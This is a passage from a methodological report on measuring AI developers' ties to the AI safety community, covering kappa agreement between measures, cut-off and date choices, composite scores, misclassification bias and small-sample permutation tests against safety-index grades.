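A negative kappa means that the two measures agree less often than chance would predict. It does not show that signing the statement makes a company less likely to join the Forum, because −0.24 is the most likely result for two unrelated measures with groups of these sizes. Only one of the seven developers is outside the Forum. If that developer were chosen at random, the probability of choosing Meta or Amazon, the two without an executive's signature, would be two in seven. The measures would then agree on six developers, and kappa would be 0.59. The probability of choosing a company with an executive's signature would be five in seven, and kappa would then be −0.24. No other value is possible.

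The same calculation works for every pair of columns without unknowns at the end of 2024.

| Pair of measures | Developers on which they agree | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's signature and US agreement | 6 | 3.7 | 0.70 |
| Chief executive's signature and any executive's | 5 | 3.3 | 0.46 |
| Any executive's signature and US agreement | 4 | 2.9 | 0.28 |
| Chief executive's signature and Forum membership | 4 | 3.1 | 0.22 |
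| US agreement and Forum membership | 3 | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| Any executive's signature and Forum membership | 4 | 4.6 | −0.24 |

Three of these pairs agree on four developers, but their kappas range from −0.24 to 0.28 because the groups differ in size, which changes how much agreement would be expected by chance. Kappa alone is therefore hard to interpret with so few companies, and a researcher should report the counts and the names of the disputed developers alongside it.

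The two signature rules have a kappa of only 0.46, although both use the same list of names. Chief executives' signatures match US agreements better, differing only on Google DeepMind. If the coder also counts the early access that Google DeepMind promised the British government in 2023, these two measures produce identical groups and kappa rises to 1.

Funding has too many unknowns to include in the table. Suppose Tallinn counts as a funder. If Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI received no EA-linked money, funding would produce the same groups as chief executives' signatures, and kappa would be 1. If all four received some, kappa would be 0. The available evidence cannot rule out either result, so a researcher who replaced the question marks with zeros would report perfect agreement without having observed it.

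### How the choice of companies changes kappa

Adding companies to the sample can change kappa a great deal, even if nothing about the original seven changes. Suppose a researcher adds five invented developers that are not in the Forum and whose executives did not sign. The measures now agree on nine of the twelve companies, or 0.75. Five of the twelve have a signature and six are members, so expected agreement is (5/12 × 6/12) + (7/12 × 6/12) = 0.5. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.50.

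| Sample | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven developers | 4 of 7 | 4.6 | −0.24 |
| With five more that have neither tie | 9 of 12 | 6.0 | 0.50 |
| With five more that have both ties | 9 of 12 | 9.3 | −0.13 |
| With Inflection AI and Stability AI | 4 of 9 | 5.3 | −0.36 |

The measures still disagree about xAI, Meta and Amazon when kappa is 0.50, a value that would suggest moderate agreement. The improvement in kappa comes entirely from adding companies that nobody would have argued about. Adding one such company makes kappa positive, at 0.14. Adding more raises it further, but never above 0.73 while the measures disagree about the same three developers.

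Adding five companies with both ties also raises agreement to nine out of twelve, but leaves kappa below zero. When nearly every company has both ties, many matches are expected by chance.

The last row of the table uses two real start-ups, Inflection AI and Stability AI. The Center for AI Safety lists their chief executives among the signatories of the 2023 statement, but neither company is on the Frontier Model Forum's list of members. If each signature counts for the company where the signatory worked at the time, the two companies add two disagreements between the measures, and kappa falls to −0.36.

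Real companies with neither tie are hard to identify. DeepSeek is an obvious candidate because it is not a Forum member, but a coder would have to check the complete list of signatories for its executives before giving it a zero on both measures. A coder also can't assume that a Chinese company has no signatories, because the October 2024 copy of the list includes a research scientist at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and a research director at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. ByteDance would count as tied if any employee's signature were enough. SenseTime might count even if only executives' signatures counted, depending on whether a research director is an executive.

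The right sample depends on the research question. To test whether the measures can separate well-connected AI companies from unconnected ones, a researcher needs some unconnected companies in the sample, and the higher kappa is then a fair result. Those companies should be left out if the question is which large American developers are closest to the safety community, because a measure can separate connected from unconnected companies and still be useless for comparing the large developers. The codebook already requires researchers to state the population. They should do so before calculating kappa, because a disappointing result is likely to tempt them to add companies.

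### The developers that switch sides

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers that count as strongly tied in every column of the table where they have a score, on both dates. This makes them safe choices for a strongly tied group, but their ties may not be equally strong or current. For example, OpenAI's funding score of 1 comes from a grant that ran out years ago.

xAI switches more often than any other developer. At the end of 2024 it was strongly tied only under the executive rule. By the middle of 2026 it had lost that tie with the departure of its two signatories and gained another through its US testing agreement, so its classification had changed in opposite directions on two measures. The chief-executive rule and Forum membership class it as weakly tied throughout.

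In 2024, Meta scored a 1 only for the Forum. It later scored a 1 for signatures because it hired Dawn Song, and the rule is that a person's signature counts for their new employer when they move. This does not mean that Meta's existing leaders had changed their minds about extinction.

Meta's score for testing agreements depends on what the coder counts as an agreement. Even its reputation as a holdout in June 2026 came from unofficial accounts. The New York Times relied on four people for its report of government pressure on Meta, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Stanciuc noted that Meta had not confirmed the substance of the exchanges.

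Reports also differ on how far Meta committed itself at the White House meeting that August. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that day that the companies involved "may choose to participate", but Nolan reported two days later that those present had agreed. The later report is better evidence that Meta accepted the reviews, but Meta still scores 0 under a rule that requires a signed agreement.

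Microsoft's classification depends on whether the measure counts signatures from other executives or only from the chief executive, because two of its executives signed the 2023 statement but its chief executive did not. Counting other executives is better for a company of Microsoft's size, where the chief executive is unlikely to be the only person with a say in how the company tests its models. Under the testing measure, Microsoft moves from weakly to strongly tied because it signed its US agreement in May 2026.

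Amazon is strongly tied under Forum membership and weakly tied under every other measure that can classify it. It scores 1 for membership because the rule accepts any current Forum member. Its later score of 0 for executives' signatures is provisional, because someone who signed while working elsewhere could have joined Amazon since 2023.

Google DeepMind was weakly tied on only one measure at the end of 2024, because the coding rule did not count the British institute. A leadership change in August 2026 made its score under the chief-executive rule uncertain as well.

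### Moving the cut-off

The effect of a cut-off is clearest for employee signatures, because that measure is a count rather than a yes or no. The table applies different cut-offs to the October 2024 counts.

| Signatures needed to count as strongly tied | Weakly tied developers |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Amazon |
| 3 to 6 | Amazon, Meta, xAI |
| 7 to 15 | Amazon, Meta, xAI, Microsoft |
| 16 to 29 | Amazon, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic |
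| 30 to 64 | Every developer except Google DeepMind |

A cut-off of 16 makes Anthropic weakly tied, which is hard to believe given its history. This happens because the count isn't adjusted for how small the company was in 2023. The counts are also approximate, so if the cut-off is close to a developer's count, one missed name could misclassify the developer. A cut-off of ten is safer because it falls in the wide gap between Microsoft's 6 and Anthropic's 15. The coder may look for such gaps in the ties data, as long as the cut-off is final before anyone looks at the testing data.

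The natural alternative for the Forum measure is to count only the founders, which makes Meta and Amazon weakly tied along with xAI. The classification then differs from the executive rule only on xAI, and kappa between the two rises from −0.24 to 0.70. Amazon also becomes weakly tied on every measure that can classify it.

The testing-agreement measure can use looser cut-offs as well as stricter ones. Accepting the August 2026 reviews as an alternative to a signed agreement would move Meta into the strongly tied group and leave only Amazon in the weakly tied one. Counting any help for the US institute would move Amazon too, because it promised the institute $5 million in computing credits to help develop ways to evaluate model safety. That is half the institute's $10 million in funding for 2024, although credits for its own cloud services probably cost Amazon less than their face value.

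Amazon's gift contributes to the institute's work, but the measure is about access to a developer's models, which the gift does not provide. If the gift counted, it would be hard to justify excluding membership in the institute's consortium. The Frontier Model Forum joined that consortium as a founding member in February 2024, so every Forum member would then have at least an indirect link to the institute. The two measures would overlap so much that agreement between them would mean little.

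### Moving the date

The end of 2024 is an arbitrary cutoff, and moving it a few months earlier changes two of the columns. The first US agreements date from 29 August 2024 (NIST, 2024), so with a cutoff of 30 June, all seven developers would count as weakly tied on that measure, leaving no strongly tied group for comparison. With a cutoff of 30 April, Meta and Amazon would also still be outside the Forum.

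The one-year margin has a similar effect. For a model released on 31 December 2024, it counts only ties in place by the end of 2023, when the Forum consisted of its four founders. Meta, Amazon and xAI are then weakly tied under Forum membership. Under the executive rule, Meta and Amazon are weakly tied, and xAI is uncertain because its co-founders may have signed in 2023 or 2024. Kappa for the two measures is 0.70 if they signed by the end of 2023, and 1 if they signed later, since the measures would then agree on all seven developers. Without the margin, kappa was −0.24, so the apparent conflict between the two measures depends partly on not requiring a waiting period.

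The agreements NIST announced on 5 May 2026 reduced the weakly tied group from five developers to two. Until then, xAI was in both this group and the weakly tied group for Forum membership. Afterwards the two groups had no member in common, and kappa between the two measures fell from 0.13 to −0.24.

How closely executives' signatures and US agreements match as measures depends on how a researcher treats job changes. At the end of 2024, the kappa between them was 0.28. If signatures stay with the companies where people signed, the agreements of May 2026 raise kappa to 1, which is perfect agreement, because Meta and Amazon then make up the weakly tied group on both measures. If signatures follow people, Dawn Song's move to Meta and the departures from xAI keep kappa at 0.30, which is weak agreement.

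The latest usable scores also differ in date by measure. Those for signatures are from July and August 2026, while those for agreements and Forum membership are from June. Scores from different months can be compared if nothing relevant happened in between, but a coder should confirm this for each developer. Using one past date for every measure, as the scores for the end of 2024 do, avoids the problem but relies on older evidence.

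### Choosing the corporate unit

The usual result under the chief-executive rule depends on applying the rule inconsistently. For Google DeepMind, it counts the head of the laboratory, Demis Hassabis, but for Microsoft, it counts the head of the parent company, Satya Nadella. If the rule used parent companies throughout, only Anthropic and OpenAI would count as strongly tied at the end of 2024, because Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not sign.

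Scoring the divisions that train models would have the opposite effect. Microsoft would score 1 through Mustafa Suleyman, the signatory who took over its AI division in 2024. The weakly tied group at the end of that year would then be Meta, Amazon and xAI, the same three as when only the Forum's founders count. This version better fits the codebook's choice of unit.

Google DeepMind's change of leadership complicates that choice. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, would run it as a senior vice-president and report to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu is not among the fifty names the Center for AI Safety showed in January 2026, so a coder has to check the fuller copy. If he did not sign, the division-level rule classes Google DeepMind as weakly tied and Microsoft as strongly tied by late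 2026, the reverse of the usual version's result in 2024.

Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role* reported that Hassabis stepped down as CEO and became Google DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It would be odd to conclude from this that Google DeepMind had moved away from the safety community. A rule that depends on one job title can give the opposite result when a company reorganises, even if the signatory stays. The executive rule is less fragile here because a senior vice-president and two vice-presidents from other parts of Google also signed in 2023. On the 2023 signatures, Google scores 1 whether the coder looks at the laboratory or the parent company.

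Official records also differ in whether they name a laboratory or its parent company. The Forum lists "Google" as a member, while the US institute signed with "Google DeepMind". Matching names exactly would give Google DeepMind a 0 for Forum membership, and kappa between that measure and executives' signatures at the end of 2024 would drop from −0.24 to −0.40. The codebook avoids this error by crediting the laboratory with ties that its parent formed on its behalf.

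The US institute named xAI as its partner in May 2026, three months after SpaceX took over xAI. A coder who uses SpaceX as the unit has to decide whether an agreement in xAI's name still counts. If it doesn't, xAI becomes weakly tied on that measure again. The score under the chief-executive rule is 0 for either company, because Elon Musk runs both.

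## Combining the measures into one score

The five measures put different developers in the weakly tied group. Instead of choosing between the measures, a researcher could add them up, so that a developer with all five ties would score 5 and one with none would score 0. Whether this total means anything depends on how the measures relate to a developer's actual closeness to the AI safety community.

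### Symptoms of a trait or parts of a whole

A reflective measure is a symptom of an underlying trait. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, gives the example of how much autonomy employees feel they have. People who feel they have a lot will tend to agree both that they do their work in their own way and that they make their own decisions. In symbols:

answer = (strength of the trait's effect × trait) + everything else that affects the answer

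The same trait affects every answer, so the answers should correlate. Dropping one question makes the scale less precise but does not change what it measures.

Formative measures are parts that together make up the whole, and they need not agree. In the simplest version, which Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, call a composite, the researcher chooses a weight for each part and adds them up:

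score = (weight 1 × measure 1) + (weight 2 × measure 2) + ...

Dropping a part or changing a weight changes what the score means, as Kruasom (2026) points out in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*.

Bollen and Bauldry distinguish composites from causal indicators, which affect a real underlying variable without fully determining it. For example, a hospital stay can change how healthy people think they are. Causal indicators must all correspond to the same concept, whereas a composite can combine almost anything.

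One suggested thought experiment helps tell whether measures are symptoms or causes of a trait. The measures are symptoms if a change in the trait would change all of them, and a measure is a cause if a change in it would change the trait.

The five measures are better described as parts of a company's ties to the safety community than as symptoms of them. If Amazon's leaders became much more worried about extinction, they might hire people from METR, but they could not go back and acquire an early investor from effective altruism, and the US testing centre might still have little interest in their models. If Amazon instead hired ten people from METR and nothing else changed, its ties would be stronger, because those hires are ties. A recruit from METR gives the safety community a route into the company and a signature does not, so the measures do not share one concept closely enough to be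 causal indicators, and their sum is a composite.

The reflective description would suit a different subject, such as how seriously a developer's leaders take catastrophic risk. Hiring, signing and cooperating would then all be effects of one attitude, and if they disagreed, some would be poor indicators of it. In a composite, disagreement between the measures doesn't suggest that any of them is wrong.

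The researcher has to decide from the definition whether the measures are reflective or formative, because the kappas between pairs of measures, which run from −0.24 to 0.70, cannot show which they are. Edwards warns that reflective measures may disagree only because someone designed them badly, and that formative measures can agree by accident.

Edwards also objects to formative measurement in general. He compares a total of unlike things to a survey question that asks about three things at once, so that nobody can tell which one the answer refers to. The objection applies here because Meta and xAI each had one recorded tie at the end of 2024, but of different kinds. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) argues for causal indicators, but that does not justify adding up five ties that lack a common concept.

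### Three scores for the seven developers

A composite score can still be a useful summary if readers can see how the researcher built it. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written for people who rank countries, sets out ten steps, starting with defining what the score should measure. It advises choosing measures for their relevance to that definition rather than their availability. This is hard to follow here because the most relevant measures, staff and money, have the most missing data.

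Three combined scores show how the choice of formula affects the result. The first adds the five measures with equal weights. The second doubles the weight of staff and money, the two channels of influence. The third records only whether a developer has at least one tie of people or money. All three use each measure's score for the end of 2024, apply the executive rule for signatures, and count Tallinn as a funder. Where an entry is unknown, the table gives the lowest and highest possible totals.

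| Developer | Equal weights (maximum 5) | Staff and money doubled (maximum 7) | At least one tie of people or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 4 to 5 | 5 to 7 | Yes, through the 2017 grant |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 2 to 4 | 2 to 6 | Unknown |
| Meta | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | Unknown |
| Amazon | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | Unknown |
| xAI | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | Unknown |

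With equal weights, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score above Meta, Amazon and xAI whatever the missing entries turn out to be. Doubling the weight of staff and money makes the most sense in theory but gives the least certain result, because those are the measures with missing entries. OpenAI's lowest possible total, 5, then equals Meta's highest, and Microsoft could overtake OpenAI.

The people-or-money rule can show that a developer is tied but not that it isn't, so it produces no weakly tied group. In a sum, a developer can make up for a low score on one measure with a high score on another, and the weights set how much is needed. With the doubled weights, one former METR employee makes up for having neither a US testing agreement nor Forum membership. Under the people-or-money rule, no amount of signing or cooperation can replace a missing channel.

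The OECD also discusses multiplying the measures, which makes it harder for a high score on one to offset a low score on another. This goes too far when each measure is scored 0 or 1, because a single 0 makes the product 0. At the end of 2024, only Anthropic would certainly score 1, though OpenAI would too if it had a staff tie.

Weighting the five measures equally is also a choice. Two of them concern channels, two concern cooperation and only one, signatures, concerns belief, so belief gets half the weight of either of the others. If each kind of tie gets a third of the total instead, signatures count for 1/3 and each of the other measures for 1/6. On recorded ties alone, xAI then scores 1/3 and Meta and Amazon score 1/6 each, although all three had the same score under equal weights.

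Equal weights also do not give measures equal influence on the ranking. Edwards shows that the measures that vary most tend to dominate a total. For a measure that takes only the values 0 and 1, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of developers that score 1. The variance is 6/7 × 1/7, or 0.12, for Forum membership and 5/7 × 2/7, or 0.20, for executives' signatures. If xAI joined the Forum, every developer would score 1 for membership, and the measure would no longer affect the ranking.

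### What to do with unknown values

Nine of the 35 entries behind the table are unknown, all of them for staff or funding. Dropping every developer with a missing entry is the simplest remedy, but it would leave only Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Filling the gaps with estimates is no safer. According to the OECD, most methods assume that the gaps are random, or at least that other recorded facts explain them. Hires at well-connected companies get more attention, so the gaps here may well depend on the ties themselves, which no statistical test can detect.

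Two common shortcuts for handling unknown values are to score them as 0 and to divide a developer's points by the maximum available on the measures with known values.

| Developer | Unknown as 0, equal weights | Unknown as 0, doubled weights | Known measures only, equal weights | Known measures only, doubled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
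| Google DeepMind | 4 | 6 | 80% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 2 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Meta, Amazon and xAI | 1 each | 1 each | 33% each | 33% each |

Google DeepMind ranks above OpenAI if unknowns count as 0 and staff and money count double, but below it if the researcher ignores unknowns. The order changes because the entry for OpenAI's staff is missing. If the researcher found one person at OpenAI from an alignment organisation, OpenAI's score with the double weights would rise from 5 to 7, equal to Anthropic's.

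It is safer to keep the ranges and check which conclusions hold for every possible value. Nine unknown entries, each either 0 or 1, can be filled in 512 ways. If a developer needs 80% of the maximum to count as strongly tied, the cut-off with equal weights is 4 points. In all 512 cases, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are strongly tied, and Meta, Amazon and xAI are weakly tied. Only Microsoft is undecided, since it needs both a staff tie and a funding tie to reach 4. With doubled weights, the cut-off rises to 6 points and OpenAI is undecided as well.

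Even the equal-weight result depends on whether Tallinn counts as a funder. If he does not and Google DeepMind's funding entry becomes unknown, Google DeepMind's total is 3 to 4 and its result is undecided too.

The latest scores are less certain. Microsoft now has a staff tie and a US testing agreement, so its equal-weight total rises to between 4 and 5, the same range as OpenAI's. Google DeepMind has also gained a US agreement, which would bring its total to 5, but its staff entry is unknown until a coder confirms that Allan Dafoe still works there, so its range is also 4 to 5. Microsoft's staff tie is a single former research scholar, yet with doubled weights it adds as many points as the testing agreement and Forum membership together. Changing the weights can't fix this problem, because the measure records one employee and a hundred as the same tie.

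### How company sustainability ratings disagree

Investors have faced a similar problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, for which several agencies each combine dozens or hundreds of indicators into one score per company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. A company in one agency's top tenth for ESG could be below average for another. Credit ratings from different agencies, by comparison, correlate at about 0.99.

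Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement between agencies to three sources. Scope is what an agency includes, so one may count lobbying while another leaves it out. Measurement is how an agency scores an item, so one may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Weight is how much each item counts.

To separate the effects of scope, measurement and weight, they sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories, averaged each agency's indicators within a category, and estimated the weights that best reproduced its published rating. They then recalculated each pair of ratings with identical weights on the shared categories, so that any remaining difference came from measurement. They attributed the difference due to categories that only one agency covered to scope, and the rest to weight.

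Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight was still minor.

The tie scores are also more sensitive to coding rules than to weights, so a coder's time is better spent on the rules. When unknowns count as 0, doubling the weight of staff and money changes the ranking only by moving Google DeepMind past OpenAI. Switching from the executive rule to the chief-executive rule for signatures takes a point each from Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft's highest possible equal-weight total falls to 3, which makes it certain to be weakly tied under the 80% cut-off, and xAI drops from level with Meta and Amazon to last place.

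Agencies disagreed even about public facts. Their records of whether a company belonged to the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility scheme, correlated at 0.92, but their records of whether one person was both chief executive and chair correlated at only 0.59. This finding should carry over, so a second coder is worth having even for Forum membership.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that analysts specialise in companies rather than categories. A coder who already thinks of Anthropic as close to the safety community might search harder for its ties than for Amazon's. Coding all seven developers on one measure before starting the next should reduce that risk.

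The ESG study's percentages do not apply to the five measures of ties. The study compared finished composites from six agencies that were all trying to rate broadly the same thing, whereas the five measures are parts of one composite and are meant to record different things. Its method also needs data on hundreds of companies. With only seven developers and five measures, a statistical estimate of the weights would mostly fit noise, and the OECD advises against such analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators.

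### When to use one score and when to keep five

A single score can limit cherry-picking if the researcher fixes it in advance. Suppose that ties have no relation to testing, and that each of five independent measures has a 20% chance of showing a striking gap by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and a researcher could report only that one. Fixing a score in advance leaves a single result to report, but naming one main measure in advance works equally well. Choosing a score afterwards makes cherry-picking easier, because two sets of weights and three treatments of unknowns already give six versions to pick from.

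Adding measures together can also reduce noise. If five measures record the same trait with independent errors of equal size, the typical error of their average is that of a single measure divided by √5, or about 2.2. In the ESG study, agencies' scores for water and energy correlated at 0.36 and 0.38 on average, but their overall environmental scores correlated at 0.53, which suggests that some errors cancelled out. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) later concluded that ESG scores contain useful information despite the disagreement, but they opposed standardising the ratings because that would fix an imperfect measure in place and companies could manipulate it.

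The noise argument does not apply to a sum of the five ties, because they record different traits. Adding a signature to a staff count does not correct an error in the count. The argument does apply to several measures of the same tie. A search of a developer's staff, a search of the former staff of alignment organisations and a count of co-authored papers all reflect contact between the same two groups of people. A researcher could reasonably combine them into one staff score, as long as the papers were not about joint tests.

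Separate measures are better for studying influence because each records a different mechanism. If developers with staff ties test more and those with signatures do not, hiring is the more likely route of influence, but a combined score would hide that. A combined score also carries over contamination from testing agreements and Forum membership, the two partly contaminated measures, which make up two of its five points under equal weighting. Doubling the weights on staff and money cuts the contaminated measures' share from 40% to 29%, but makes the score rely more on the measures with missing entries.

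One score is the right choice for questions about overall connection rather than a mechanism, such as when a researcher studying something else needs to adjust for how well connected each company is. In that case, the records should be nearly complete, and the result should hold under other reasonable weights. For the seven developers, the five separate measures should come first, with the equal-weight range as a supplement. The OECD recommends making any composite easy to break down into its parts, so the researcher should print each developer's five entries beside its total and mark the unknown ones.

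## How the choice of measure changes a comparison of developers' testing

Any measure will probably put some developers in the wrong group. If those errors are unrelated to testing, the gap in testing between strongly and weakly tied developers will usually look smaller than it is. But errors that are related to testing can make a large gap appear where none exists.

### Errors unrelated to testing

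Let *s* and *w* be the shares that test among developers whose ties are truly strong and truly weak. The researcher sees only the labels that the measure gives. Let *a* be the share of "strong" labels that are right and *b* the share of "weak" labels that are right. If the errors are unrelated to testing, a wrongly labelled developer tests as often as others with the same true ties, so each labelled group is a mixture:

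rate among developers labelled strong = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

rate among developers labelled weak = *b* × *w* + (1 − *b*) × *s*

Subtracting the weak group's rate from the strong group's gives:

observed gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (*s* − *w*)

Suppose developers with strong ties to the AI safety community test at a rate of 90% and those with weak ties at 40%, and that 80% of the "strong" labels and 70% of the "weak" labels are right. The group labelled strong then tests at a rate of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%. The group labelled weak tests at 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90%, or 55%. The labelling errors shrink the gap from 50 percentage points to 25, because they multiply it by 0.8 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.5.

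If *a* and *b* add up to exactly 1, the labels carry no information and the gap disappears. If they add up to less than 1, the gap changes sign, and strongly tied developers appear to test less. Aigner (1973) derived the equivalent result for regression in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*. Epidemiologists call such errors non-differential, and they usually pull an estimated effect towards zero, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence*.

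A small gap could therefore mean either that ties matter little or that the labels are poor. A large gap is more credible, provided the labeling errors are unrelated to testing. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* explains that such errors make a real effect harder to detect but should not make false alarms more common.

In principle, the researcher could undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed gap by *a* + *b* − 1. But nobody knows *a* and *b* for the five measures, and the corrected gap depends heavily on them. An observed gap of 25 points implies a true gap of 31 points if the divisor is 0.8, and 83 points if it is 0.3.

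The formula also gives only the average result, and with seven developers the actual result can be far from it. Suppose three of the four developers with strong ties test, and one of the three with weak ties does. The true gap is 75% − 33%, or 42 points. Now suppose the coder mislabels one strongly tied developer as weak. If that developer is the one that doesn't test, the measured gap rises to 75 points. If it is any of the other three, the measured gap falls to 17 points. The average over the four possible mistakes is 31 points, as the formula predicts, but no single mistake produces that gap. *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness* gives the same warning about medical studies, where a single estimate can be too high even if the bias is downward on average.

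Labeling mistakes distort a comparison most when they fall in a small group, as *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) points out about labels in general. Forum membership classes only xAI as weakly tied. If that label is wrong, *b* is 0 and the multiplier is *a* − 1, which cannot be positive. The comparison would then show either no difference or a difference in the wrong direction. If instead one of the six members were mislabeled, the multiplier would be 0.83.

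### Errors caused by testing

Contamination produces a different kind of error, because a developer is labeled "strong" partly as a result of testing. In a hypothetical industry of twelve developers, six have real ties to the safety community and six have none. Three in each group test, so the true gap in testing rates is zero. Two of the testing developers without ties then sign agreements with a government institute, and the researcher counts each agreement as a tie.

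| Rule for counting a developer as tied | Labelled strong | Of these, test | Labelled weak | Of these, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ties only | 6 | 3 (50%) | 6 | 3 (50%) | 0 points |
| Real ties or an agreement | 8 | 5 (63%) | 4 | 1 (25%) | 38 points |
| Agreement only | 4 | 4 (100%) | 8 | 2 (25%) | 75 points |

The last row assumes that two of the testing developers with real ties also signed. The formula for unrelated errors would give a gap of zero in every row, because it multiplies the true gap, which is zero. It fails here because the agreements, and so the errors in the labels, depend on which developers test.

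With 1,200 developers in the same proportions, the gap would still be 38 or 75 points, but it would look much more certain. *Who Is the Regression About?* relies on an earlier proof by Battaglia and colleagues that the margin of error shrinks as data are added while the bias stays the same.

The bias can also make the gap look too small. A government may press a developer it distrusts for an agreement because the developer's testing looks weak, as may have happened with Meta in 2026. That would make agreements more common among poor testers. Staff counts could have a similar problem. *Who Is the Regression About?* studied LinkedIn data labelled by a language model and found that the model tended to miss better-paid people in the group of interest. Those misses accounted for the whole bias. If the developers that test most also employ the most discreet safety staff, a LinkedIn search will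 understate their ties.

A contaminated measure can also contain ordinary errors that shrink the gap. These errors might offset the effect of the contamination, so a plausible gap is not evidence that the measure is sound.

### How much seven developers can prove

Even if every label is correct, a gap between such small groups could be a coincidence. A permutation test measures how easily chance could have produced it. The test assumes that ties are unrelated to testing, so the "weakly tied" labels could equally well have gone to any of the developers. The researcher lists every way of assigning the same number of labels and calculates the gap for each. The one-sided p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the observed one. It is one-sided because it counts only gaps in the expected direction, with strongly tied developers testing more.

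If one of the seven developers is weakly tied, there are seven ways to assign that label. The real assignment is always one of them, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/7. If two developers are weakly tied, there are 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 possible pairs, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/21.

| Weakly tied developers | Possible arrangements | Smallest possible p-value | Measure with a group of this size at the end of 2024 |
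|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 | Forum membership |
| 2 | 21 | 0.048 | Any executive's signature |
| 3 | 35 | 0.029 | None |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 | Chief executive's signature |
| 5 | 21 | 0.048 | US testing agreement |

Researchers commonly treat a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Comparing developers by Forum membership cannot produce a significant result, even if xAI tests nothing and the six members test everything. Comparing them by executives' signatures or by US agreements can at best produce a p-value just below 0.05.

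These are also best cases. Suppose that only one developer, D, does not test, and that the weakly tied group consists of D and one other. Six of the 21 possible pairs of developers include D, and all six give the same gap between the groups, so the p-value is 6/21, or 0.29. With so few developers, a high p-value is little evidence that ties don't matter. A low one makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule out any other explanation. The test also treats the developers as independent, although some own parts of others.

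### Trying the measures on published ratings

By 2026, the seven developers differ mainly in how well they test. Comparing them on whether they test at all would show no gap under any measure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all seven among the companies whose policies set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers' testing under "risk assessment", using six indicators: tests for dangerous capabilities, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities, trials of whether a model helps people cause harm, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. Reviewers from a panel of seven experts choose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averages their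 grades. In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+ and xAI got a D−. The index did not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

The index uses the usual American scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3 points, a D+ 1.3 and a D− 0.7. The table applies the classifications from the end of 2024, before any of the models graded in the 2026 edition were released. The two earlier columns use the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published that December.

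| Measure | Weakly tied developers with a grade | Gap, July 2025 | Gap, December 2025 | Gap, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's signature | Meta, xAI | 1.50 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| Any executive's signature | Meta | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| US testing agreement | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 1.25 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Forum membership | xAI | 1.75 | 1.33 | 1.35 |

Strongly tied developers have better grades under every measure, but the gap varies a lot. In July 2026, the gap under Forum membership was more than twice the gap under executives' signatures. The two differed only because Forum membership puts xAI in the weakly tied group, while executives' signatures put Meta there. In December 2025, both measures gave the same gap because Meta and xAI both had a D.

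The gap also shrank between editions, although the classifications stayed the same. Under the chief-executive rule, it fell from 1.77 to 1.30 after December 2025 because Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades dropped from B to C+, while the average for Meta and xAI stayed at 1.0. Anthropic's and OpenAI's testing may have got worse, or the panel, which had gained a member, may have graded more strictly.

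The missing grades for Microsoft and Amazon could matter more than any of this. If each had received a grade between F (worth 0) and C+, the July 2026 gap would be between 0.65 and 1.80 under the chief-executive rule. Under the executive rule, it would be between −0.28 and 1.33, so even its direction is uncertain. With only five graded developers, no p-value can be below 0.1.

### Graders who belong to the safety community

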